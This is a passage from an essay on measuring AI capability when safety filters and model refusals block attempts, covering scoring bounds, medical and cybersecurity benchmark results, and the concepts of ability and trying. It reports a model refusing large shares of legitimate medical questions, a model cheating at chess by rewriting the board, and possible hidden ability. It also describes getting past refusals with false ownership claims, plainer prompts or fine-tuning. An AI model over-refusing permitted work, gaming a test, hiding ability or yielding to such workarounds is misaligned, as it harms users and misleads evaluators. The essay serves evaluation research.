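In the example above, the model solved 40 tasks and never attempted 50, so its success rate on the full set lies between 40% and 90%. We leave out the fallback's 20 successes because they are another model's work. The width of the range equals the share of missing tasks. On Terminal-Bench, if we treat only the assisted tasks as missing, Fable 5.1's range is 79% to 88%, which is narrow enough to be useful. On SRE Bench it is 11% to 85%.

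Eight biomedical tests show how much the scoring of blocked attempts can matter. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compares Fable 5 with two older Claude models and GPT-5. On the text tests, the other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions. Fable 5 refused far more, and all 1,945 of its refusals were returned under its own name with no fallback, so f was zero. The table gives Fable 5's results on the four text tests, with ranges calculated from the counts.

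| Test | Refused | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals dropped | Range | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 222 of 1,273 | 79.7% | 96.6% | 80–97% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 200 of 1,000 | 65.0% | 81.3% | 65–85% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA Text (specialist exam questions) | 305 of 2,450 | 57.7% | 66.1% | 58–70% | 54.6% |
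| RareBench (rare disease diagnosis) | 1,115 of 1,122 | 0.4% | 67% | 0.4% to nearly 100% | 27.7% |

Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on every test once they exclude the questions it refused. On MedXpertQA Text, Fable 5 leads however those questions would have turned out, because even the bottom of its range is above GPT-5's score.

The PubMedQA result is less clear. Opus 4.6 answered 766 of the 1,000 questions correctly, while Fable 5 attempted 800 and got 650 right. To beat Opus 4.6, Fable 5 would have needed to get 117 of the 200 refused questions right, or about 59%. It got 81% of the others right, so it probably would have done so, provided the refused questions weren't much harder. Comparing its 81.3% with the other models' scores on all 1,000 questions doesn't settle this. Scoring all four models on the 800 questions that Fable 5 answered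 would be fairer and needs no new data.

### Why dropping tasks can mislead

Real filters block tasks by subject, so the tasks that remain are not a fair sample of the test. If blocking were random, dropping the blocked tasks would only make the estimate less precise. MedQA draws on different stages of the American medical licensing exam, and 92.3% of Fable 5's refusals came from Step 1, which covers basic science. The shares that Okonkwo and colleagues report imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest. Its score of 96.6% is therefore for an exam with less basic science than the one the other models took.

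Refused questions can cover different subjects from the rest without being harder. Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 incorrectly. Of the 258, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models, and at least 179 of those must be questions Fable 5 refused. This is good evidence that Fable 5 could have answered most of the refused questions, and that dropping them did little harm to the estimate. Other evaluators could make the same check whenever they have results from models that didn't refuse.

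On RareBench, Okonkwo and colleagues gave each model a list of a patient's symptoms and asked for ten ranked diagnoses. Fable 5 produced only six usable answers, four of which ranked the correct disease first. That is a success rate of 0.4% over all the cases or 67% over the usable ones, but six answers are too few for either figure to be very informative.

Okonkwo and colleagues then repeated the 1,115 refused cases with a plainer prompt that no longer cast Fable 5 as a clinical support system. It answered 104, and 39.4% of its first diagnoses were right, compared with 20.9% to 27.7% for the other models on the full test. They rightly warn against reading this as a lead, because the 104 cases were selected by the filter. Fable 5 refused 48.8% of one group of 82 cases, and those it answered were mostly adult autoimmune diseases. It refused 99.7% of another group of 624, largely severe metabolic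 disorders of childhood. (The paper assigns these rates to the first prompt, but the sizes of all the groups add up to 1,115, which suggests the rates come from the second.) The group of 82 made up 7% of the repeated cases but about 40% of those answered.

Partial answers can also narrow the range of possible scores. For 39 of the 305 refused MedXpertQA questions, the reply contained substantial clinical reasoning before the block. A specialist could grade that reasoning but might not be able to tell which answer the model would have chosen.

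### Working backwards from published scores

When evaluators publish two scores but no count of refusals, we can sometimes work out the count. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond at 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures.

The difference, 37.62%, is the share of questions that the fallback model answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that many. It answered 55.56% correctly itself, so it can't have refused more than the remaining 44.44%. It therefore attempted at most 62.38% of the questions and answered at least 55.56 / 62.38, or 89.1%, of those correctly.

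This assumes that the questions Fable 5 answered scored alike in both figures. They would if Vals AI took one set of runs and marked the fallback's answers wrong, but two separate sets of runs could differ a little by chance. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the size of the test as 198 questions, so the range is roughly 75 to 88 refusals. (A score of 93.18% is 184.5 questions, so it must be an average over more than one run.)

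The fallback model's own score gives a closer estimate. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists 92.42% for that model in the row that matches GPQA. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the refused questions, Fable 5 refused 37.62 / 92.42 of the test, or 40.7% (about 81 questions), and answered 93.7% of the rest correctly. On this estimate, the two models were about equally accurate, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th only because of missing answers.

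A direct count of refusals would be better. Vals AI names GPQA among the four benchmarks that refusals mainly affected, but does not publish a count alongside the score. Newer models' runs will not provide one either, because Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page. It stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores have bunched together near the top.

The range for the refusals on GPQA happens to be narrow because it is only as wide as the share of questions that neither model solved, which was under 7%. The same reasoning applied to the two SRE Bench scores would put the fallback-assisted share anywhere from 12% to 89%. The true share was 74%, and no one could have worked that out from the scores.

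The arithmetic can also expose figures that don't fit together. For Agents' Last Exam, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. The overall rate has to be an average of the other two, weighted by the number of tasks in each group:

22.0 = (1 − b) × 22.8 + b × 17.6

This gives b = 0.8 / 5.2, or about 15%. Because the published rates are rounded, b could be between 13% and 17%. But the same article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and if b were 35%, the overall rate would be 21.0%.

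Perhaps the 17.6% covers only some of the flagged tasks. If 35% of tasks were flagged, their combined pass rate would have to be 20.5% to bring the overall rate to 22.0%. That could happen if the tasks that switched models partway did better than the other flagged tasks. The 35% may instead count individual runs, or include tasks that the evaluators later excluded. The number of tasks behind each percentage would show which explanation is right. The 22.8% may still be a fair measure of Fable 5's own work, but without those counts we don't know whether it leaves out about a seventh of the exam or more than a third.

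### What zero successes can prove

Suppose a model makes K attempts at a task and every one fails. If its chance of success on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^K. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this equal to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)^K = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/K

After K failures in a row, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/K. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* sets its lower cut-off this way, treating 128 failures in a row as evidence that the success rate is below 3/128, or about 2.3%.

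K should count only attempts, not blocked prompts. When a filter blocks a prompt, the answer is empty whether the model would have succeeded every time or never, so the empty answer is not evidence for either. If every prompt is blocked, K = 0. The chance of the observed result is then (1 − p)^0 = 1 for every value of p, and the upper bound stays at 100%.

ExploitBench shows how large the mistake can be. Anthropic's classifiers flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 runs on this test of browser attacks. Suppose the other three runs had failed. Someone who counted all 410 as failures would put the model's success rate below 0.7%. With K = 3, the exact calculation puts it below 63%. (The 3/K shortcut is reliable only when K is larger than about 20.)

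The blocked runs would count if the question were about the product. Four hundred blocked prompts are good evidence that people who send similar prompts to this product will rarely get an attack out of it, but poor evidence about a person who searches for a prompt that gets through, because her prompts won't be similar. Similarly, refusals by the model belong in K if we want a × s, the chance that a prompt reaching the model leads to a solution, but not if we want s.

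The bound applies to a particular task only if all K attempts were at that task. If the failed attempts were spread over many tasks, the bound applies only to the average success rate across those tasks.

### Capability as a curve

All these calculations estimate a single success rate. Voudouris and colleagues argue that no single rate can measure a capability. They compare benchmark scores to a thermometer made of whatever is lying around. Suppose we dip several tubes of liquid, some chocolate and two people's hands into a cup of tea, and record whether each liquid passes its line, the chocolate melts and each person flinches. If five of the eight tests are positive, we report the tea's temperature as 62.5%. That figure would tend to rise with the heat of the tea, but it has no unit, and a different collection of objects would give a different answer.

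They define a capability instead as a relation between success and the demands of the task, written

p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour we are interested in, π stands for the relevant features of the situation, and θ for the fixed properties of the system. For arithmetic, π might include the number of digits. For a cyberattack, it might include the number of steps, the novelty of the flaw and the specialist knowledge required. To measure the capability, we keep the system fixed, vary these features and record how the chance of success changes.

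Evaluators have to measure the features before the test. Many evaluators use item response theory, a statistical method from exam research that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together from a table of right and wrong answers. Voudouris and colleagues object that a question is then "difficult" because many models failed it, so its difficulty can change when somebody adds another model to the table. Blocks make this worse, because if several models have similar filters and the evaluator records every block as a failure, an easy question about viruses will rank among the hardest in the test.

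A curve lets us estimate how a model would do on missing tasks from how it does on tasks of the same difficulty. In the earlier example, the model solved 40 of the 50 tasks it attempted. Suppose it solved 27 of 30 short ones (90%) and 13 of 20 long ones (65%). If the 50 missing tasks were 10 short and 40 long, we would expect it to solve 9 of the short ones and 26 of the long ones. Its expected success rate on the full test would then be 75%, a little below the 80% we get by dropping the missing tasks. This estimate is much more informative than a range of 40% to 90%, but it assumes that length is the only relevant difference between the missing tasks and the others.

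METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a well-known curve of this kind. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task, fits a curve of a model's success rate against that time, and reports the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, called the model's time horizon. Because the difficulty scale is based on human working time, it doesn't depend on which models METR tests.

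Blocks can distort a time horizon too. Suppose a model's success rate on tasks of t hours is 1 / (1 + t/8). It completes 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks, so its horizon is eight hours. If a filter blocks a fifth of the tasks at every length and the evaluator counts these as failures, the curve becomes 0.8 / (1 + t/8). This crosses 50% at 4.8 hours, so the measured horizon falls by 40% although the model is unchanged. If the filter blocked more than half of the tasks at every length, the curve would never reach 50% and there would be no horizon to report.

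Human time is also only one kind of demand a task makes. Debugging and writing an exploit might each take a person an hour but be hard for quite different reasons, so performance on one may not predict performance on the other.

### Inferring a blocked ability from harmless tasks

Voudouris and colleagues rely on this kind of prediction when they propose estimating a dangerous ability from harmless tasks of similar structure. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* provides some evidence for part of this idea. In its algebra experiments, multiplying a model's success rates on single steps predicted its success on longer chains of steps fairly well, with a correlation between 0.69 and 0.96. But the researchers built the chains themselves, so they knew exactly which steps each one contained.

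Claude's cybersecurity results allow a rougher test on real tasks, because Anthropic published the model's results with the filter off. On Vibe Code Bench, a harmless coding test, Vals AI scores Fable 5 at 90.35% and Opus 4.8 at 82.72%. Fable 5's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are therefore about twice those of Opus 4.8. Suppose an evaluator knew only this and Opus 4.8's results on attacks, and assumed that Fable 5's odds would also be twice as high on attacks.

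| Test | Opus 4.8 | Prediction for the stronger weights | Actual result, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 78.1% | 87% | 83.8% |
| Firefox 147 (writing a working attack) | 8.8% | 16% | 88.4% |

The first prediction is good. The second is so far out that a regulator who relied on it would have badly underestimated the model.

Claude Opus 5 provides further evidence of this. Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of its training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. On harmless work, Opus 5 performs close to the restricted models. It scored 32.10% on Vals AI's five tasks in autonomous language-model research, compared with 35.03% for Fable 5.1. It is also better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws in software, but Anthropic reports that it is "substantially behind Mythos 5" at exploiting them. An evaluator who extrapolated from harmless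 programming would probably have greatly underestimated the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

Voudouris and colleagues could fairly reply that a single coding score isn't a curve, and that nobody had first worked out what makes an exploit difficult. If a Firefox attack takes ten equally hard steps, Opus 4.8's overall success rate of 8.8% corresponds to 78% per step, and Mythos 5's 88.4% corresponds to 99% per step. An evaluator who had measured those per-step rates on harmless versions of the same steps would have predicted the gap. But she would first have needed to identify the steps and find harmless tasks that required the same skills. For exploits, that knowledge would have to come largely from studying successful attacks, which the filter prevents outsiders from doing.

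The inference is therefore more reliable for abilities close to ordinary programming, such as recognising a flaw, than for those that a developer can train separately. Because an extrapolation can be too low by this much, it shouldn't be the only reason for lighter precautions. It may be more useful as a warning that a model that does very well on the harmless version could also have the dangerous ability, even if a filter kept anyone from seeing it.

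### Supplying the earlier steps

When an obstacle affects only one part of a task, an evaluator can sometimes test the other parts by supplying the missing output. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) developed this method in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* for models that work with images and video as well as text. They divided ten complex tasks into 46 steps and recorded which steps depended on which. They tested twelve models on each step with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps in the prompt, and with incorrect answers to those steps.

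If giving the model correct answers to the earlier steps greatly improves the result, it could do the step being tested and was failing at an earlier one. If not, the weakness is in the step itself. On reasoning tasks, correct answers to the earlier steps raised the average success rate from 0.41 to 0.72, so more than half of the apparent reasoning failures were due to earlier mistakes, such as misreading the image. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72% to 75% of errors remained even with this help.

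The step that models found hardest was often not the one where being given the answer helped most. In one six-step task, models did worst on the fifth step, but giving them the answer to the second raised success on the whole task from 0.27 to 0.65. On average, giving models the most useful answer provided 84% of the benefit of giving them all the answers.

In ten of the twelve models, *incorrect* answers to the earlier steps also improved performance on reasoning tasks, perhaps because even a wrong answer shows the model how to break the problem down. If so, part of the rise to 0.72 may come from this hint about method, and the figure may somewhat overstate what the models can do unaided.

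For blocked attempts, the method works best when the obstacle comes early and the later steps are harmless. If an agent lacks the program to unpack a file, the evaluator can give it the unpacked contents and see whether it goes on to find the flag. The method is harder to apply when the obstacle is a filter. Suppose an exercise requires an agent to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it to retrieve the flag, and the filter stops only the second step. The evaluator can supply a working exploit and test the third step, as long as the exploit doesn't also trigger the filter.

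Say the agent finds the flaw in 90% of runs and, given the exploit, retrieves the flag in 80%. Its success rate on the whole exercise is then

0.9 × (rate on the blocked step) × 0.8

which lies between 0 and 72%. That range is still wide. But if the agent had found the flaw only 5% of the time, its success rate on the whole exercise could be at most 5%, however good it was at writing exploits. A low rate on a permitted step therefore limits what the model can do alone without anyone having to observe the dangerous step. The limit holds only for this route to the flag, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who can find the flaw herself and needs help only with the exploit.

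### What a report of results should state

Readers can calculate any of the scores above if the report gives the number of tasks in each test that were set, blocked, refused by the model, attempted and solved. It should also give the number that a fallback took over and how many of those the fallback solved. Percentages alone aren't enough, as Agents' Last Exam shows. The report should also name the fallback and give the test date, since Anthropic changed both the filter and the fallback for biology within three months of Fable 5's release.

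The headline figure can follow any of the conventions, as long as the report names the convention and gives the lower and upper bounds next to the figure. If the evaluator narrows that range with a curve or an extrapolation from harmless tasks, she should state what she assumed about the missing tasks. Comparing two models requires a common set of tasks, which usually means scoring both on the tasks that neither refused and reporting separately how many each refused.

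It also helps to break the missing tasks down by subject and difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute points out that when a fallback answers a request made to a Claude model, Anthropic's interface doesn't report which category of rule the original request triggered. A second run with the fallback off recovers that information.

Publishing results for individual tasks would be better still. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) calls releasing such data exactly what the field needs. With it, an outsider could check whether the refused questions were easy for other models, as Okonkwo and colleagues did for MedQA. Evaluators who have to keep their questions private can still number the tasks and publish the outcome of each.

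Evaluators who report a result of zero should also report K, the number of real attempts. If K is 300, they can add that the success rate is probably below 1%. If K is zero, they should write "no attempts" in the table instead of a score.

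## How far the comparison with human ability holds

Before recording "no attempts", an evaluator has to decide what counts as an attempt. The idea of an attempt comes from describing people, as do the ideas of masks, impeded intentions and what someone would do if she tried. Philosophers developed these ideas using examples of golfers, swimmers and patients in comas. How well each idea fits a language model depends on how much human psychology it requires.

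We ascribe abilities to things as well as people. Kittle's examples from scientific writing include enzymes that are not able to digest fibrous proteins and physicists' hope that the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider would be able to detect the Higgs boson. An enzyme's ability can also be masked. An inhibitor, a molecule that binds to the enzyme, can stop it from working until the inhibitor comes off, whereas boiling usually destroys the ability for good. An input filter is like the inhibitor, and training that really erased a skill would be like boiling.

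But an enzyme can't try to do anything, so these cases support the claim that a model can have abilities without supporting the conditional account of what those abilities are. They fit the trigger version of Jaster's success view better, because it doesn't depend on trying.

Psychology offers a closer comparison. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, or underlying knowledge, from performance. Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers who compare people with machines should adopt the distinction. An English speaker who knows the grammar may still lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because her memory runs out. If she fails to understand Mandarin, it is because she never learned it. Babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support,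 but they still drop their toys because they control their hands poorly.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. The definition does not mention knowledge. One of their examples is similar to a refusal. To test whether an animal recognises itself, researchers mark its body and show it a mirror. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because it has no interest in removing the mark.

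### What demanding tests hide

In a standard test of whether children understand false beliefs, they predict where someone will look for a toy that was moved while she was out of the room. According to *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), children start to pass such tests between the ages of three and five, but tests that need less language suggest that infants of 15 months already have the right expectation. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 children, which found that they tend to understand words before they can say them. Psychologists explain such gaps by task demands, the parts of a test that are hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure.

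Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same pattern in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. They tested each ability in two formats, one more demanding than the other.

In the demanding format for grammar, Hu and Frank showed the model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked which was more correct. In the easier format, they checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. They tested the prediction of a passage's last word in the same two ways. For reasoning, the model had to either write an answer or only assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though the tempting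 answer is $3.

Models generally did better in the easier format, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller models. The effect of size was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for puzzles like the one about the coat. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points in its training, and the easier format revealed its abilities earlier. An evaluator who uses only the demanding format may therefore mistake larger models' ability to cope with the test for the sudden appearance of the ability being tested.

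Hu and Frank compare small models with young children in only one respect, which is that less capable subjects lose more when a test makes extra demands. The easier format also varies between tests. They mention another study in which models were better at producing answers than at choosing them, perhaps because its wrong options were designed to mislead.

Results from later models complicate the comparison. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) repeated the grammar comparison in 101 languages with six families of models. In the table, base models have had no assistant training, and guessing would score 50%.

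| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the largest base model in each family | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), base | 84.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), base | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 4, after assistant training | 76.1% | 82.3% |

The gap persists on average, but it almost disappears in the base version of Gemma 4. That model is only slightly larger than Gemma 3, so size can't be the whole explanation. After assistant training the gap reverses, so an evaluator who trusted only the probabilities would underestimate the model. Some of the reversal may be because Chen and Jumelet scored the trained models' sentences inside a chat format. In languages with very little text online, most models score not far above chance in either format, so there is little hidden knowledge to find.

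### Fair conditions for different subjects

Firestone borrows the term "species-fair" for comparisons that allow for each subject's limitations, which may mean giving people and machines different tests. Most of his examples concern programs that classify images. Researchers fooled these programs with changes too small for people to see, and some concluded that machines process images quite differently from us. Another team then designed changes to work even after the image passed through a model of the human retina. The changes that made the programs mistake a cat for a dog now looked doglike to people too.

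In another case, programs confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar things such as a crossword puzzle. The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than they would have by chance.

The same problem affects tests of language models. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which people beat models at complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) tested models on recalling the item one, two or three places back in a sequence. The weakest model misunderstood the two- and three-place versions even after seeing examples, so its low score was poor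 evidence about its memory.

A fair test can also confirm a difference between models and people. Firestone cites nine image networks that learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task trivial, and no unfair feature of the test seemed to explain the result.

It can be hard to say which demands of a test are unfair. Models do well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but worse when the alphabet is scrambled. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool. The evaluator should provide the tool if counting is a separate skill, but if following an unfamiliar order is part of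 reasoning by analogy, the tool does part of the task the test is meant to measure.

A filter is a much clearer case, since blocking a request isn't part of solving a hacking exercise. To test the model fairly, evaluators therefore have to turn the filter off, much as a fair test of a baby can't depend on the use of its hands.

### Knowing whether a model tried

When a person fails a test, we can usually find out whether she was trying. We can watch her work, ask her, or offer her money to do better. If she says she did her best, looks exhausted, and fails again even when offered a large reward, she probably can't do the task.

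All of this evidence is weaker for a model. A long transcript may record a determined search or a model making no progress. If a promise of money in the prompt improves the score, the new wording may simply have been clearer. A model's report on its own effort is another output whose reliability we would have to test. Its written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* cites research in which models often changed their answers after receiving a hint but mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases.

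We therefore can't conclude that a model is incapable when it fails despite having every apparent incentive to succeed. To infer whether it was trying, evaluators have to look at how its outputs change with the task, as in the behavioural test for trying, or at its internal states.

One method works for both people and models. Psychologists who suspect someone of faking memory loss may give her questions with two possible answers. If she gets only 30 out of 100 right, she probably recognised the right answers and avoided them, because someone guessing would score that low only about four times in 100,000. The same result from a model would be suspicious, but the puzzle about the coat is a reason for some caution. Hu and Frank found that larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answers, so a model can also score below chance through an honest mistake.

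### Who controls the obstacle

Kittle retells the case of Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns. A filter is like Ben's rope because someone else can remove it.

A coma or a phobia is a condition of the person. If a man's phobia makes him unable to touch a red sweet, we can usually rely on him not to touch one, because ending the phobia would probably take treatment, time and his cooperation. We can't safely assume the same about a model. Its operator can switch off a filter that blocks its attempts, and anyone who has the weights can train away its refusals without its cooperation. A claim that a model "cannot" do something therefore helps us predict what will happen only if we know who can remove the obstacle and how easily.

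### Practice and copies

A driving licence from twenty years ago is still some evidence that its holder can drive, because she is the same person and people usually gain and lose skills slowly. A model's test result doesn't carry over in this way, because a single round of fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals or teach it something new. The retrained model is more like a twin of the tested one, if we follow the convention that changing the weights makes another model. It needs to be tested again whether or not we accept that convention.

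Developers can also copy a model and run it thousands of times from exactly the same starting point. A person can't be tested this way because they remember earlier questions and get tired. With a model, evaluators can change one condition and keep everything else the same. They can also easily find out whether a failure was typical, whereas one poor result from a person may reflect a bad night's sleep.

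Attackers also benefit when a model has no memory of earlier conversations. A bank clerk who has turned away a fraudster may recognise him when he returns with a better story, but such a model will consider each story afresh unless the company tracks the account. We therefore shouldn't infer from a model's few firm refusals, as we might from a clerk's, that persistence won't work. Copies of a model also tend to share the same weaknesses, so if a thousand copies all fail to find a flaw, that is weaker evidence that the flaw is hard to find than if a thousand engineers all fail.

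### From one success to the next

If someone translates a difficult poem well, we expect her to also be able to order lunch in that language. According to the blog post *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that we can't generalise this way from a machine's performance to its competence.

Tests of how well models understand other minds provide some evidence for this. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task. On average, the models correctly answered about 95% of questions about people with several desires, but only about 60% on the "yummy-yucky" task, which comes from research on very young children's understanding of other people's tastes. Median accuracy on questions about what someone else perceives was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*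 (2026) found that even using words such as "a" and "the" involves separate skills. Models could be good at predicting these words without combining them flexibly with nouns or using them appropriately in conversation.

The results in *CogToM* may exaggerate the unevenness, because the models had to answer immediately with a letter. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can fail a problem when allowed a little "thinking" text and solve it when allowed more. People are uneven too, and some wrongly answer $3 to the puzzle about the coat. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

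A model's failures also don't generalise as a person's do. If an adult couldn't count the r's in "strawberry", we would doubt that she could read. Models have made this mistake because they receive text as tokens instead of letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that one failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability. An evaluator therefore needs a broader sample of tasks for a model than for a person, and should be especially cautious when a filter has removed a whole subject from the sample.

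### Will not or cannot

Jaster's idea of an overriding reason helps distinguish a vegetarian who won't eat a steak from a man with a severe phobia who can't touch a spider. The vegetarian might eat the steak if she were starving, but the man might be unable to touch the spider even to save his life.

By this standard, many refusing models are more like the vegetarian. Suppose a model declines to attack a computer but agrees after the user says she owns it. Its refusal depends on what it has read, and a false claim of ownership may work as well as a true one. The model trained never to attempt the task is more like the man with the phobia, because no prompt will get it to try.

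If a model refuses a task it could be persuaded to attempt, its refusals reveal little about its skill, and they protect the public only until somebody finds a reason for the request that it accepts. Evaluators should spend their time looking for one. If no prompt can produce an attempt, more persuasion is wasted effort, and evaluators should instead find out how much retraining it would take.

At that point, the human distinction between being unable and being unwilling is no longer useful. To a customer who can only send prompts, a perfectly trained model is like a person who can't do the task, but to someone who has the weights, it is closer to a person who refuses, except that its behavior can be changed without persuading it.

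*Lessons from a Chimp* accepts that a model able to do harm creates a risk even if it has no tendency to do so, but considers this a different order of risk, because "if models are fully compliant, you can tell them what to do". This is reassuring only if the people giving the instructions are trustworthy, since a compliant model would also obey a thief.

### The warning from ape-language research

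*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and eleven colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is about research into scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The paper compares this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Francine Patterson reported more than 1,000 signs from a gorilla called Koko. Many researchers thought they would soon be able to talk to apes.

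Herbert Terrace shared these hopes when he began working with a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded and counted the exchanges between Nim and his trainers, but the recordings showed that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" consisted of 16 signs that mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". After Terrace published his results in 1979, funding for the research collapsed.

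Firestone uses Nim as an example of a fair test, because sign language removed the disadvantage of a chimpanzee's vocal tract and Nim still didn't learn grammar. This is compatible with Terrace's analysis, which showed that Nim had unintended help. Elicitation needs checks for both obstacles and unintended help, since a prompt that gets around a model's difficulties can also give away the answer.

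Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in scheming research, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and language that too readily attributes human motives to models. One study they discuss reported that models cheated at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept this finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, and these may just have been bad moves. They also point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, may waver between the two, and nobody would find this alarming. A model told both to finish its work and to shut down may be wavering in the same way.

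When an attempt is blocked, for example because a model stops halfway through a hacking exercise, the model may be hiding its ability, or it may have lost track of the task or received conflicting instructions. An evaluator who suspects that the model has a motive to hide its ability should remove the possible source of that motive, run the exercise again and see whether the score rises.

Summerfield and colleagues concede that the analogy fails in one respect, because AI models are improving quickly and chimpanzees were not. Waiting for every possible control may delay a useful warning. They also reject the argument that the stakes justify a lower standard of evidence, because the importance of a conclusion shouldn't affect how we judge the evidence for it. That seems right, although a company can still take precautions against something it thinks is only fairly likely.

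Defenders of the scheming research can also fairly reply that the amount of control an experiment needs depends on its purpose. To measure a model's tendency to deceive people, researchers must show that they didn't simply instruct it to. But one success can be good evidence of a capability if the behaviour is too complicated to be an accident, as a working attack on a browser is and Nim's 16 signs were not. One clear violation is also enough to refute a claim that a model always follows its rules.

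The dispute about language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about the actor's own desires. A defender of goal language can answer that the character still has goals, and that users mostly deal with the character. Describing the assistant's goals may be the best way to predict what it will do, even if the underlying model has none. This defence is reasonable while the predictions succeed, but an evaluator who changes the prompt may be testing a different character.

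### Trying without human psychology

Harding and Sharadin's thin notion of trying avoids much of this dispute because it depends only on what best explains an output. In this sense, we can say that a chess program is trying to trap a queen, and we can test the claim by moving the queen.

Applying this notion of trying also requires us to consider rival explanations, a safeguard the ape researchers lacked. If Nim was trying to form a sentence, the order of his signs should have depended on what he meant. If he was only trying to get an orange, he would have repeated the useful signs in almost any order until he got it, which is much closer to what he did.

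Millière and Rathkopf give a further reason not to require that a model work the way a person does. A model might add numbers by a method no person uses, and if that method works for new numbers, the model can add. They recommend starting research from human abilities and revising the categories as researchers learn how models work.

The thin notion of trying doesn't support the predictions we can usually make when a person tries. A student who works hard on one exam question will probably work hard on the next, because she wants to pass. A model that attempts one question, in the thin sense, may refuse the next, or pursue a different goal when the wording changes, so evaluators have to check for attempts across the whole test.
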